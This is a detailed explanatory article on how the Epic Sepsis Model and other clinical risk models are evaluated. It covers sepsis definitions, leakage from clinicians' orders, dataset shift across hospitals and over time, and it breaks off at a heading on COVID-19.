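A vendor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for this model on these patients, depending only on the definition of sepsis. At Michigan, the measured AUROC was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's range, so a different definition could plausibly explain a good part of the gap. But Dutta and colleagues didn't test a billing label, and they studied a different version of the model, so their result can't show how much of the gap the definition explains.

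The model did best by AUROC on SEP-1, although its training label was Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues didn't investigate the reason, but their data suggest two. Patients who met SEP-1 seem to have been sicker, and very sick patients are easier to tell from the rest. About 22% of them died in hospital, compared with 19% under the Adult Sepsis Event. (For Sepsis-3, the paper prints 14.2% beside counts that give 8.9%, and either figure would be the lowest of the three.)

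The later onset under SEP-1 probably also raised the model's measured accuracy. The researchers judged each encounter by its highest score before onset. A typical SEP-1 patient had 5.8 hours, or about 23 scores, to reach a high one. A typical patient under the Adult Sepsis Event had 1.7 hours, or about seven scores. For patients without sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the whole stay under every definition.

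Ranking the definitions by precision-recall area gives a different order. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. To draw the precision-recall curve, researchers lower the alert threshold step by step and plot PPV against sensitivity at each step. The area under the curve is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. It is 1 for a perfect model and equal to the incidence for a model that guesses, because sepsis is about as common in a random group of patients as in the whole hospital.

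Random guessing would therefore have a precision of 0.029 for Sepsis-3 but only 0.012 for SEP-1, which is why SEP-1 could have the highest AUROC without the highest precision. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity under both definitions, the PPV would be 19.5% for Sepsis-3 but 8.8% for SEP-1, because SEP-1 cases are rarer. The model separated SEP-1 cases from non-cases better than it did Sepsis-3 cases, but not by enough to make up for there being fewer than half as many SEP-1 cases.

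Dividing each precision-recall area by its chance level puts the three definitions back in the order given by the AUROC. The model did about 13 times as well as chance on SEP-1, 8 times on Sepsis-3 and 6 times on the Adult Sepsis Event. Dutta and colleagues write that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of precision and calibration but not of how well the model ranked patients. Precision matters more to a nurse answering alerts, but a definition that includes more patients can raise it without any improvement in the model.

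Calibration also depends on the definition. A score can't be the correct probability of both an outcome that affects 2.9% of patients and one that affects 1.2%. After the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for the Adult Sepsis Event and 0.07 for SEP-1. Even the smallest gap, five percentage points, is larger than the share of patients who had sepsis under any of the definitions.

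### Sepsis that nobody treated

All four rules depend on somebody having noticed the illness. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event require cultures and antibiotics, while billing codes and SEP-1 require a clinician to have documented it. If doctors blame a patient's breathlessness on heart failure and she dies of an untreated infection, she doesn't count as a sepsis case under any of the rules. A study would count any alert the model raised for her as a false alarm, and training the model on her record would make it less likely to raise such alerts.

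Leaving real sepsis cases out of the count makes a model's PPV look too low, because some of the alarms counted as false were correct. It probably also makes the sensitivity look too high, because the missing cases are the ones that were hardest to recognize. Researchers can't tell from the records how many cases are missing.

Reviewers can estimate how often a rule disagrees with expert judgement by reading whole charts. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* (2025) gives the Adult Sepsis Event a sensitivity of 70% and a PPV of 70%. If a model agreed with the experts about every patient, its measured PPV against that label would be only 70%, because the label misses 30% of true cases. Its measured sensitivity would also be 70%, because 30% of the patients with the label did not have sepsis and the model would not flag them. An automated Sepsis-3 rule from Sweden did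 better, with a sensitivity of 89% and a PPV of 88%. Even these figures may be too high, because the reviewers relied on notes by the same staff who might have overlooked the sepsis.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a mistaken label comes from outside sepsis care. Many American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. The programmes were meant for the sickest patients, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

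*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so validating it against cost, its own label, would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Removing this gap in a simulation raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

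The researchers contacted the developer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and the bias fell by 84%. Soon after the paper appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told the company to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

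## Did the model predict sepsis before doctors suspected it?

At Michigan Medicine, version 1 of the model mostly did not predict sepsis before doctors suspected it. Most of its apparent accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted all scores until discharge, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before that first order.

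### How a doctor's suspicion enters the record

A hospital record contains measurements of the patient's body, such as temperature, and records of what staff decided to do, such as an order for a blood culture. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call the second kind "clinician-initiated data". One test can supply both kinds, since a non-routine order for a white blood cell count reflects a clinician's worry and the result reflects the patient's condition.

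A doctor's decision to order a test can be more informative than the result. Doctors usually have a reason for ordering a blood test at three in the morning. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with normal blood counts from tests at unusual hours were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts.

To test how well such traces predict outcomes on their own, the team trained models on hospital charges, meaning the tests, drugs and services billed on the first day of a stay. The models also had demographic and admission details, but no vital signs or test results. Across 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals, they predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. For predicting whether a stay would last a week or more, the figures were 0.82 and 0.86. The comparison is loose,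 because the published models came from only two hospitals. It does show that a model could achieve most of the published models' performance without vital signs or test results, though it doesn't prove that models with full records rely on doctors' decisions.

### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose a 58-year-old man is recovering from a bowel operation. The inputs to the hospital's model include medical orders, and it alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 6.

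| Time | What happens | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Temperature 37.4 °C, pulse 88 | 2 |
| 08:00 | Temperature 37.9 °C, pulse 98 | 3 |
| 09:00 | A nurse finds him confused and calls a doctor | 3 |
| 09:20 | The doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures | 3 |
| 09:40 | The software recalculates his risk | 7 (alert) |
| 10:20 | A nurse gives the first antibiotics, and the score rises again | 12 |
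| 11:30 | Lactate is 2.6 mmol/L, and he meets the sepsis criteria | 12 |
| 16:00 | He is in intensive care | 35 |

The record contains no new measurement of his body between 08:00 and 09:40. If the two orders together add 0.9 to the total z in a logistic regression, a 3% risk becomes 7%. The confusion that alarmed the nurse was not a model input, so it affected the score only through the doctor's orders.

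A researcher who counts every score until discharge would give this patient a 35 and record a success. Counting only the scores from before he met the sepsis criteria would give him a 12, which is still a success, with a lead time of nearly two hours. Counting only those from before the first order would give him a 3, which is a miss. From the doctor's point of view, a miss is the fair result because the alert came 20 minutes after she had acted.

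### The same scores with three cut-offs

Kamran and colleagues ran this comparison on 77,582 hospitalizations, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated the first order for a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as the sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. They left out patients who arrived with sepsis or whose treatment began before their first vital signs. For everyone else, they used the highest score before each cut-off and the hospital's usual alert threshold of 6.

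| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order or the criteria, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 20 before clinicians ordered anything. It flagged another 18 after the first order but before they met the sepsis criteria, and another 41 only after they met the criteria. It never flagged the other 21. The earliest alerts had a PPV of 5%, about the same as the share of all hospitalizations with sepsis, so a patient with such an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as the average hospitalized patient.

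Clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The median order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met for antibiotics, 46 minutes before for cultures and 43 minutes before for lactate. Kamran and colleagues point out that SEP-1, the federal quality measure, rewards hospitals for treating early. The 2021 study counted alerts up to the time the patient met the criteria, so it credited the model with some alerts that came after a doctor already suspected sepsis. Its AUROC of 0.63 therefore probably overstates how well the model gives early warning.

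The result also depends on which order is used as the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids and 0.53 before the first blood culture. The University of Michigan's article *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives the blood-culture result as 53% and compares the model's accuracy to a coin toss. In it, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says the team suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

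### Why late scores raise the AUROC

By discharge, a patient with sepsis has usually had antibiotics, repeated tests and some organ trouble, all of which can raise the model's score. Few patients without sepsis have had as much of this, so the model usually scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, but by then the staff already know who had sepsis.

Patients with sepsis also had more chances to receive a high score because they stayed longer. Their median stay was 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for other patients. With a new score every 20 minutes, that is about 800 scores compared with about 260.

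Counting only the scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria reverses this advantage. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, or about 15 scores, whereas patients without sepsis never met them, so all the scores from their stay counted. An earlier cut-off leaves patients with sepsis even fewer scores. This may be why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, which taken literally means that patients who went on to develop sepsis tended to score lower than the rest.

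Part of the drop in the AUROC of Epic's model, from 0.62 to 0.47, may come from having less data, whichever inputs a model uses. The record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate the effect of less data from that of Epic's reliance on what clinicians did, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests, very roughly, that more than half of the drop came from using a shorter and earlier stretch of data, and the rest from Epic's reliance on clinicians' actions. The split is only a guide because the two models differ in other ways.

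The simple model's score of 0.51 is also a partial defence of Epic. That model had no access to doctors' orders and did hardly better than chance, so the test was hard for any model. Doing better was probably possible, since version 2 scored well above chance when Wong and colleagues gave it a similar test.

An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Surgeons give antibiotics to prevent infection, and doctors measure lactate for other reasons. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and some of those presumably had nothing to do with the later sepsis. The cut-off is then too early, which understates the model's performance. It can also be too late, because a doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything.

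### Late alerts at other hospitals

Kamran and colleagues studied one academic centre, but two studies elsewhere also found that version 1's alerts tended to come late. At UCHealth in Colorado, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* evaluated the model against billing codes, so an alert at any point in the stay could count as correct. The model's score reached the threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. UCHealth's set-up explains part of the delay, because it did not run the model in its emergency departments and patients received their first score a median of 7 hours after admission.

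*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median lead time of 0 minutes relative to sepsis onset at two county emergency departments in 2023. About half of the alerts therefore came no earlier than the organ dysfunction they were meant to predict. Sepsis occurred in 2,253 of the 7,183 visits with an alert and in 3,180 visits without one. These counts give a sensitivity of 41% and a PPV of 31% if timing is ignored. Within a six-hour window, the study reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%.

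### Leaked outcomes, doctors' actions and late scoring

Researchers often use "label leakage" to mean any way that information about the outcome reaches a model meant to predict it. The term covers problems that need different fixes.

In the plainest form of label leakage, the model's inputs include the outcome. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* criticizes studies that predict events during a hospital stay from that stay's diagnosis codes, which coders finalize only after discharge. A model that predicts death in hospital from a code for brain death will look excellent, but it can't work at the bedside because the code doesn't exist yet. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of hospital records, carry explicit warnings against using the codes this way. Epic's model calculates its scores during the stay, so codes finalized after discharge can't inflate its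 results when a hospital tests those live scores.

Information about the outcome can also leak into the training data in ways that are harder to spot. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes training data in which the records of patients with sepsis stop at onset, while other patients' records run until discharge. A model can then use signs of an approaching discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, to identify patients without sepsis. To prevent this, the developer has to cut both groups' records in a comparable way.

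Using clinicians' actions as inputs is different, because the information is available when the model runs. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director lists medication orders among the model's 50 variables. A score calculated at 10:20 can include an antibiotic order placed at 10:00 without using information from the future. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that a "no time machine rule", which bars such information, is therefore not enough. Whether an input is acceptable also depends on how often the model makes predictions and what staff will use them for. If the purpose is to warn a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis, the developer should remove the order or show that the model works without it.

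An evaluation that counts scores recorded after treatment has begun can overstate the accuracy of any model, even one that uses only pulse and blood pressure, since both may keep worsening. Researchers can correct this by using an earlier cut-off, without changing the model. But even the onset of sepsis may be too late a cut-off. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a survey than on a busy ward, but a gap this large suggests that an alert an hour before onset often comes after a good doctor would have acted.

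### When a late alert can still help

Epic's defenders can reply that a doctor's decisions are some of the best information in the record. A doctor who orders cultures has seen the patient's colour, heard the family's account and noticed things that no sensor measures. A model that ignored those decisions would lose this evidence. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues agree that predictions from such data are valuable, as long as users understand that their accuracy depends on what clinicians have already done. A manager planning how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow has no reason to care whether a forecast draws on doctors' suspicions.

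An alert that comes after doctors suspect sepsis can still help if some time passes between suspicion and treatment. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of the Michigan sepsis cases and a blood culture in 20%, while antibiotics came first in only 24%. In many of these cases, a reminder after the first order could still have led to earlier treatment. The alert may also reach someone other than the doctor who placed the order, such as a pharmacist or a nurse on the next shift. Emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the model's warnings.

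A cut-off at the first order of any kind is therefore too strict for judging a reminder. Kamran and colleagues also tested the scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, so alerts that followed a culture or lactate order could count, and found an AUROC of 0.55. Version 1 at Michigan thus predicted poorly which patients needed treatment, even when its scores could reflect doctors' test orders.

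A hospital that wants reminders could look only at patients who have had cultures but no antibiotics, and check whether the score separates those with sepsis from the rest. Every patient in that group has a culture order, so the order can't improve the model's results. The hospital could also track how staff respond to alerts. Aquino describes a version 1 alert that lets clinicians reply that appropriate treatment is already in place, and the share who choose that reply gives a rough estimate of how many warnings came too late.

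A reminder can also mislead doctors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that gives weight to the order may still report a high risk. If the doctor doesn't know that the score reflects her own earlier worry, she may take it as a second opinion and order more tests. A falsely low score is worse for the patient. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders cultures or antibiotics, so the score stays low for the patient who most needs an alert.

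## Why does accuracy differ between hospitals and change over time?

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.54 at one hospital and 0.84 at one health system. Differences in how researchers defined sepsis may explain part of this range. But results also varied widely among nine hospitals where a single team tested the model over the same period, and differences in method can hardly explain that variation. The hospitals treated different patients, and their staff probably tested patients and recorded data differently.

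A single hospital also changes from year to year. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a developer used to build a model and the data a hospital later applies it to.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x stand for a patient's inputs, such as age, pulse and blood results, and y for the outcome, here whether the patient develops sepsis. p(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and p(y) is the share of patients who develop sepsis. A risk model is meant to estimate p(y|x), the share of patients with a particular set of inputs who develop sepsis.

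*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution of x and y. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) divides it into three basic kinds. Below, p₁ refers to the data used to build the model and p₂ to data from its new setting.

- Covariate shift is a change in the patients' characteristics: p₁(x) ≠ p₂(x).
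- Prior probability shift is a change in how common the outcome is: p₁(y) ≠ p₂(y).
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between the two: p₁(y|x) ≠ p₂(y|x).

When a hospital opens a transplant unit, its p(x) changes because more of its patients have abnormal blood counts and several chronic illnesses. The model's estimates may still be right for these patients if the developer's data included enough people like them. Wan and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model built on adults, which may have to extrapolate when used on children.

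If a hospital moves a model from its wards, where 7% of patients develop sepsis, to its emergency department, where 2% do, p(y) changes.

A change in p(y|x) means that the same readings imply a different risk. After an operation, a fast pulse and a high white cell count are often just the body's reaction to surgery. In someone who walks into the emergency department with a cough, the same readings are stronger evidence of infection.

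Accuracy can differ even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages are a rough measure. In certain departments, some of the variables doctors routinely use to look for sepsis, including the white cell count, did not distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't. Only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

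The three kinds of shift usually occur together. The overall sepsis rate is the average of p(y|x) over all of a hospital's patients, so it can't change unless the patients or the relation changes too. But the shifts need different remedies. A hospital can often correct for a different sepsis rate by adjusting every patient's predicted risk in the same way. If the relation has changed, someone has to refit the weights or add inputs, which requires records of local patients with known outcomes.

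### Correcting for a different sepsis rate

Suppose a developer built a well-calibrated model at a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, and a second hospital, where 2% do, starts using it. If the model gives a patient at the second hospital a 20% risk, that estimate is too high because the model was calibrated to the first hospital's higher sepsis rate.

The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

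new odds = old odds × (odds of sepsis at the new hospital / odds of sepsis at the old one)

- A risk of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
- A sepsis rate of 7% is odds of 0.07/0.93 = 0.0753.
- A sepsis rate of 2% is odds of 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204.

The patient's new odds are 0.25 × 0.0204/0.0753 = 0.068, which is a risk of 0.068/1.068, or about 6%.

In a logistic regression, this is the same as subtracting about 1.3 from every patient's total z. Statisticians call it adjusting the intercept, the constant in the formula. Since every z falls by the same amount, the patients' ranking by risk and the AUROC stay the same.

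The correction matters for alerts. A hospital that intervenes when the predicted risk is 20% expects four unnecessary interventions for each patient who needed one. If the true risk is 6%, there will be about 16.

The calculation holds only if patients with sepsis have the same range of readings at both hospitals, and patients without sepsis do too. The new hospital must also know its own sepsis rate, which Wan and colleagues say is hard to obtain accurately in practice. The rate also depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, different definitions gave rates from 1.2% to 2.9% for the same encounters.

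A model can be accurate on average and still be inaccurate in a particular population. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, which its developers tested on data from 12 studies with 10,014 patients. Across all the studies, the model predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which is nearly perfect. But the studies varied so much that in a new population it could plausibly predict anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72 cases for every case that occurred.

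### Why AUROC falls when all the patients are ill

Although a change in the sepsis rate alone does not affect the AUROC, a change in the mix of patients can lower it greatly, even if every risk estimate is exactly right.

In an invented example, a community hospital and a referral hospital, which takes complicated cases from elsewhere, have 1,000 patients each. At both, a model correctly gives 200 patients a sepsis risk of 20%. The other 800 patients at the community hospital are fairly healthy and have a risk of 2%. The other 800 at the referral hospital are also ill and have a risk of 10%.

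| | Community hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases among the 800 lower-risk patients | 16 | 80 |
| Sepsis cases among the 200 higher-risk patients | 40 | 40 |
| Share of sepsis cases in the higher-risk group | 40 of 56 = 71% | 40 of 120 = 33% |
| Share of patients without sepsis in the lower-risk group | 784 of 944 = 83% | 720 of 880 = 82% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.58 |

(Pairs of patients with equal scores count as half, so with only two possible scores the AUROC is the average of the two percentages above it.)

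The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and only new information about the patients could improve its estimates. Its AUROC is much lower at the referral hospital because the patients there are more alike. Two-thirds of the sepsis cases there come from the lower-risk group, because that group is large and its risk is no longer small.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that about a third of the fall in AUROC in the study of 104 cardiovascular models came from the new patients being more alike than those in the development data. The median AUROC was 0.76 in development data and 0.64 elsewhere, and adjusting for differences in the patients raised the second figure to 0.68. The new data came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrow range of patients, so the share may be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

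Having more cases of a disease doesn't in itself lower the AUROC, which depends on how widely the patients' risks are spread. A hospital with more disease may have a wider or a narrower spread. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a test of several ovarian cancer models in which every model had a higher AUROC at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, than at other centres, where 10% were.

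A hospital therefore can't know from a low AUROC alone whether the model's weights are wrong for its patients or the patients are hard to tell apart. An unchanged AUROC can also be misleading. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a statistical test that compares a model's AUROC in old and new data to judge whether the two groups of patients are alike. In one scenario, the new patients were more varied, which raises the AUROC, but the inputs predicted the outcome less well, which lowers it. These changes offset each other, so the test wrongly indicated no difference between the groups.

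### Version 1 at nine hospitals in one network

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared version 1's performance across nine hospitals, with 806,717 encounters in all, between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital from the researchers.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
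|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The network was probably BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. Patel and colleagues list the hospitals under Oregon Health & Science University, where at least one of the researchers worked, but Wong and colleagues describe that university's patients in their 2026 study as coming from a single academic centre. Lyons had previously worked at Washington University in St. Louis and helped study version 1's alerts at BJC hospitals.

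At hospital A, the largest of the nine hospitals, the model was barely better than chance. Its accuracy was respectable at hospital C, in the same network, and staff at hospital A could have seen that result and concluded that the model worked at their hospital too.

The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, other illnesses and cancer were more common. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This is consistent with the hypothetical referral hospital above, but also with a change in p(y|x), because chemotherapy, for example, can alter the white cell count whether or not the patient has an infection. The published results don't show which explanation matters more.

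The link with the sepsis rate also depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the AUROC is barely related to it. Hospital E had twice the sepsis rate of hospital C but an AUROC only 0.02 lower, while hospital H had a much lower AUROC than either. The nine hospitals differ in many ways, so nobody can say confidently which difference caused the variation in AUROC.

The researchers infer that models of this kind may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That is reasonable if the models are judged only on how well they rank patients by risk. But such hospitals also have fewer cases, which lowers the PPV, and a better AUROC may not make up for that.

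### Two county emergency departments

Nearly all the patients in the nine-hospital study were presumably admitted or under observation, whereas most emergency department patients go home the same day. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered all 145,885 adult emergency department visits in 2023 at two hospitals in Houston's county health system, Ben Taub and Lyndon B. Johnson.

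The alert appeared in 4.9% of these Houston visits, whereas the same threshold of 6 had flagged 18% of hospitalizations at Michigan. Part of the reason is that the Houston patients were less ill on average. Sepsis occurred in 3.7% of them, compared with 7% at Michigan, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Shorter visits also produce fewer scores, so patients have fewer chances to cross the threshold. And in Houston the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. Two hospitals that choose the same threshold can therefore have very different workloads.

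Few of the alerts came at a useful time. The model alerted within the six hours before sepsis began in 550 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (10%). The study's published sensitivity of 14.7% is higher because it excludes 1,703 visits with sepsis in which the alert came outside this window. The model still did better than simulated random alerts, with a positive predictive value of 7.6% compared with 0.4%.

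The researchers think their patients differed from those Epic used to build the model. Of the Houston patients, 59% were Hispanic and 26% were Black, and many were poor. They write that racial differences "most likely" contributed to the model's poor performance. Their data don't establish this, because they didn't report the model's accuracy separately for each group. Sepsis rates differed little among the three largest groups, ranging from 3.2% of Black patients to 4.0% of Hispanic patients.

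The study gives no AUROC, so it can't show whether the model ranked patients better or worse in Houston than at the nine hospitals. Staff could also see the alerts throughout the study, so the alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

### When staff order and record tests

Two hospitals with identical patients can have different data. A laboratory value exists only if someone ordered the test, and it reaches the model only when the laboratory reports it.

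Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis. Doctors at the first hospital measure lactate only when a patient looks very ill. They test 50 patients, and 15 of them (30%) develop sepsis. Nurses at the second hospital order the test for everyone with a fever. They test 300 patients, and 30 of them (10%) develop sepsis. A model built at the first hospital with lactate orders as an input would overestimate the risk of many patients at the second, although the patients and their illnesses are the same.

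Hospitals also differ in how often patients meet the sepsis criteria before a blood count is available. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit until they have that count. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another met the criteria within that hour, before any blood count had come back. Wong and colleagues point to differences in workflow, patient numbers and access to a laboratory.

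The recorded answer to even a simple question can depend on which clinician asks it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. When the researchers asked about this, they found that some clinicians had looked into the question more thoroughly than others, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

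A model can come to depend almost entirely on a hospital's own practices. One team trained a neural network to detect hip fractures on X-ray images, with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the team compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52 when the patients were also alike in how the hospital had handled them, including the type of scanner and the urgency of the order. The network had apparently relied far more on clues about the scanner and the order than on signs of a fracture. Those clues would be worthless at a hospital that used its scanners differently.

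Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can become less accurate at a hospital that measures the model's inputs under a stricter protocol, because the developer fitted the weights to less precise data.

### How models age

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is one of Van Calster and colleagues' examples of a model becoming less accurate over time. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

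The model came to predict nearly three times as many deaths as occurred, for two reasons. Surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people who had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predicted risk. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, so patients with the same characteristics became less likely to die than before. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this overprediction.

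Success can make a model out of date as well, since staff who act on its warnings may prevent the outcomes it predicts.

### The STAT and MIT experiment

In 2022 the health news outlet STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues built replicas from Epic's published list of inputs because they did not have Epic's model. Their results therefore don't directly measure how Epic's product performed.

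The data covered about 50,000 patients from 2008 to 2019 and came from MIMIC-IV, which holds the records of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each model used 24 hours of a patient's data to predict whether the patient would meet the Sepsis-3 definition six hours later. The team trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on other patients from the same years and from three later periods.

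The researchers tried both logistic regression, the type of model Epic used for version 1, and a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's stay hour by hour. For comparison, they also built models from the inputs used by another company, Dascena, which were only six vital signs and the patient's age.

| AUROC | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
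| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

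The logistic regression's fall from 0.706 to 0.626 is the more relevant result, because version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was also a logistic regression. That loss is substantial, though smaller than the best-known one, the neural network's fall from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to chance.

The neural network's accuracy fell mainly because the hospital changed its diagnosis codes. In October 2015 it switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which uses different codes for the same illnesses. Nine of the network's inputs, including diabetes and heart failure, depended on these codes. The training data contained only the old codes, so the network could not use the new ones. When the team removed all nine inputs and retrained the network, its AUROC for 2017 to 2019 rose from 0.525 to 0.671.

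The logistic regression lost 0.08 with or without the codes, so its decline must have had another cause. Yang and colleagues call the coding change a major cause of the decline in the models with Epic's inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network.

One possible reason for the change in accuracy is that staff changed when they took samples. Between the first three years and the last, the number of blood cultures sent to the microbiology laboratory during a patient's first ten hours in intensive care fell by 16%, and the number of screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. Sepsis-3 uses such samples to date a suspected infection, and the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after arrival in intensive care to 12. Part of what the models had to predict had therefore changed, even if the disease had not. Clinical staff suggested that the hospital's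 recent mergers and partnerships, which had changed its mix of patients, might explain the new sampling habits.

The models with Dascena's inputs lost less, 0.02 for the neural network and 0.05 for the logistic regression. A pulse of 110 meant much the same in 2019 as in 2008, but codes and orders depend on rules and routines that a hospital can change quickly.

The coding change could have harmed Epic's real model, because Epic built version 1 on records from 2013 to 2015, nearly all from before the switch. If the company matched the old and new codes for each illness, the switch would have done little damage. The experiment can't show whether the real model was harmed, and it also rests on the assumption that nobody retrained the model in ten years.

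A common way of testing lets a model train on patients treated later than some of those it is tested on. When the team mixed patients from all the years and split them at random into training and test groups, the neural network with Epic's inputs had an AUROC of 0.787. A developer who reported that figure would be describing a model trained on examples from every period, whereas a model in use can't train on future patients.

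### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

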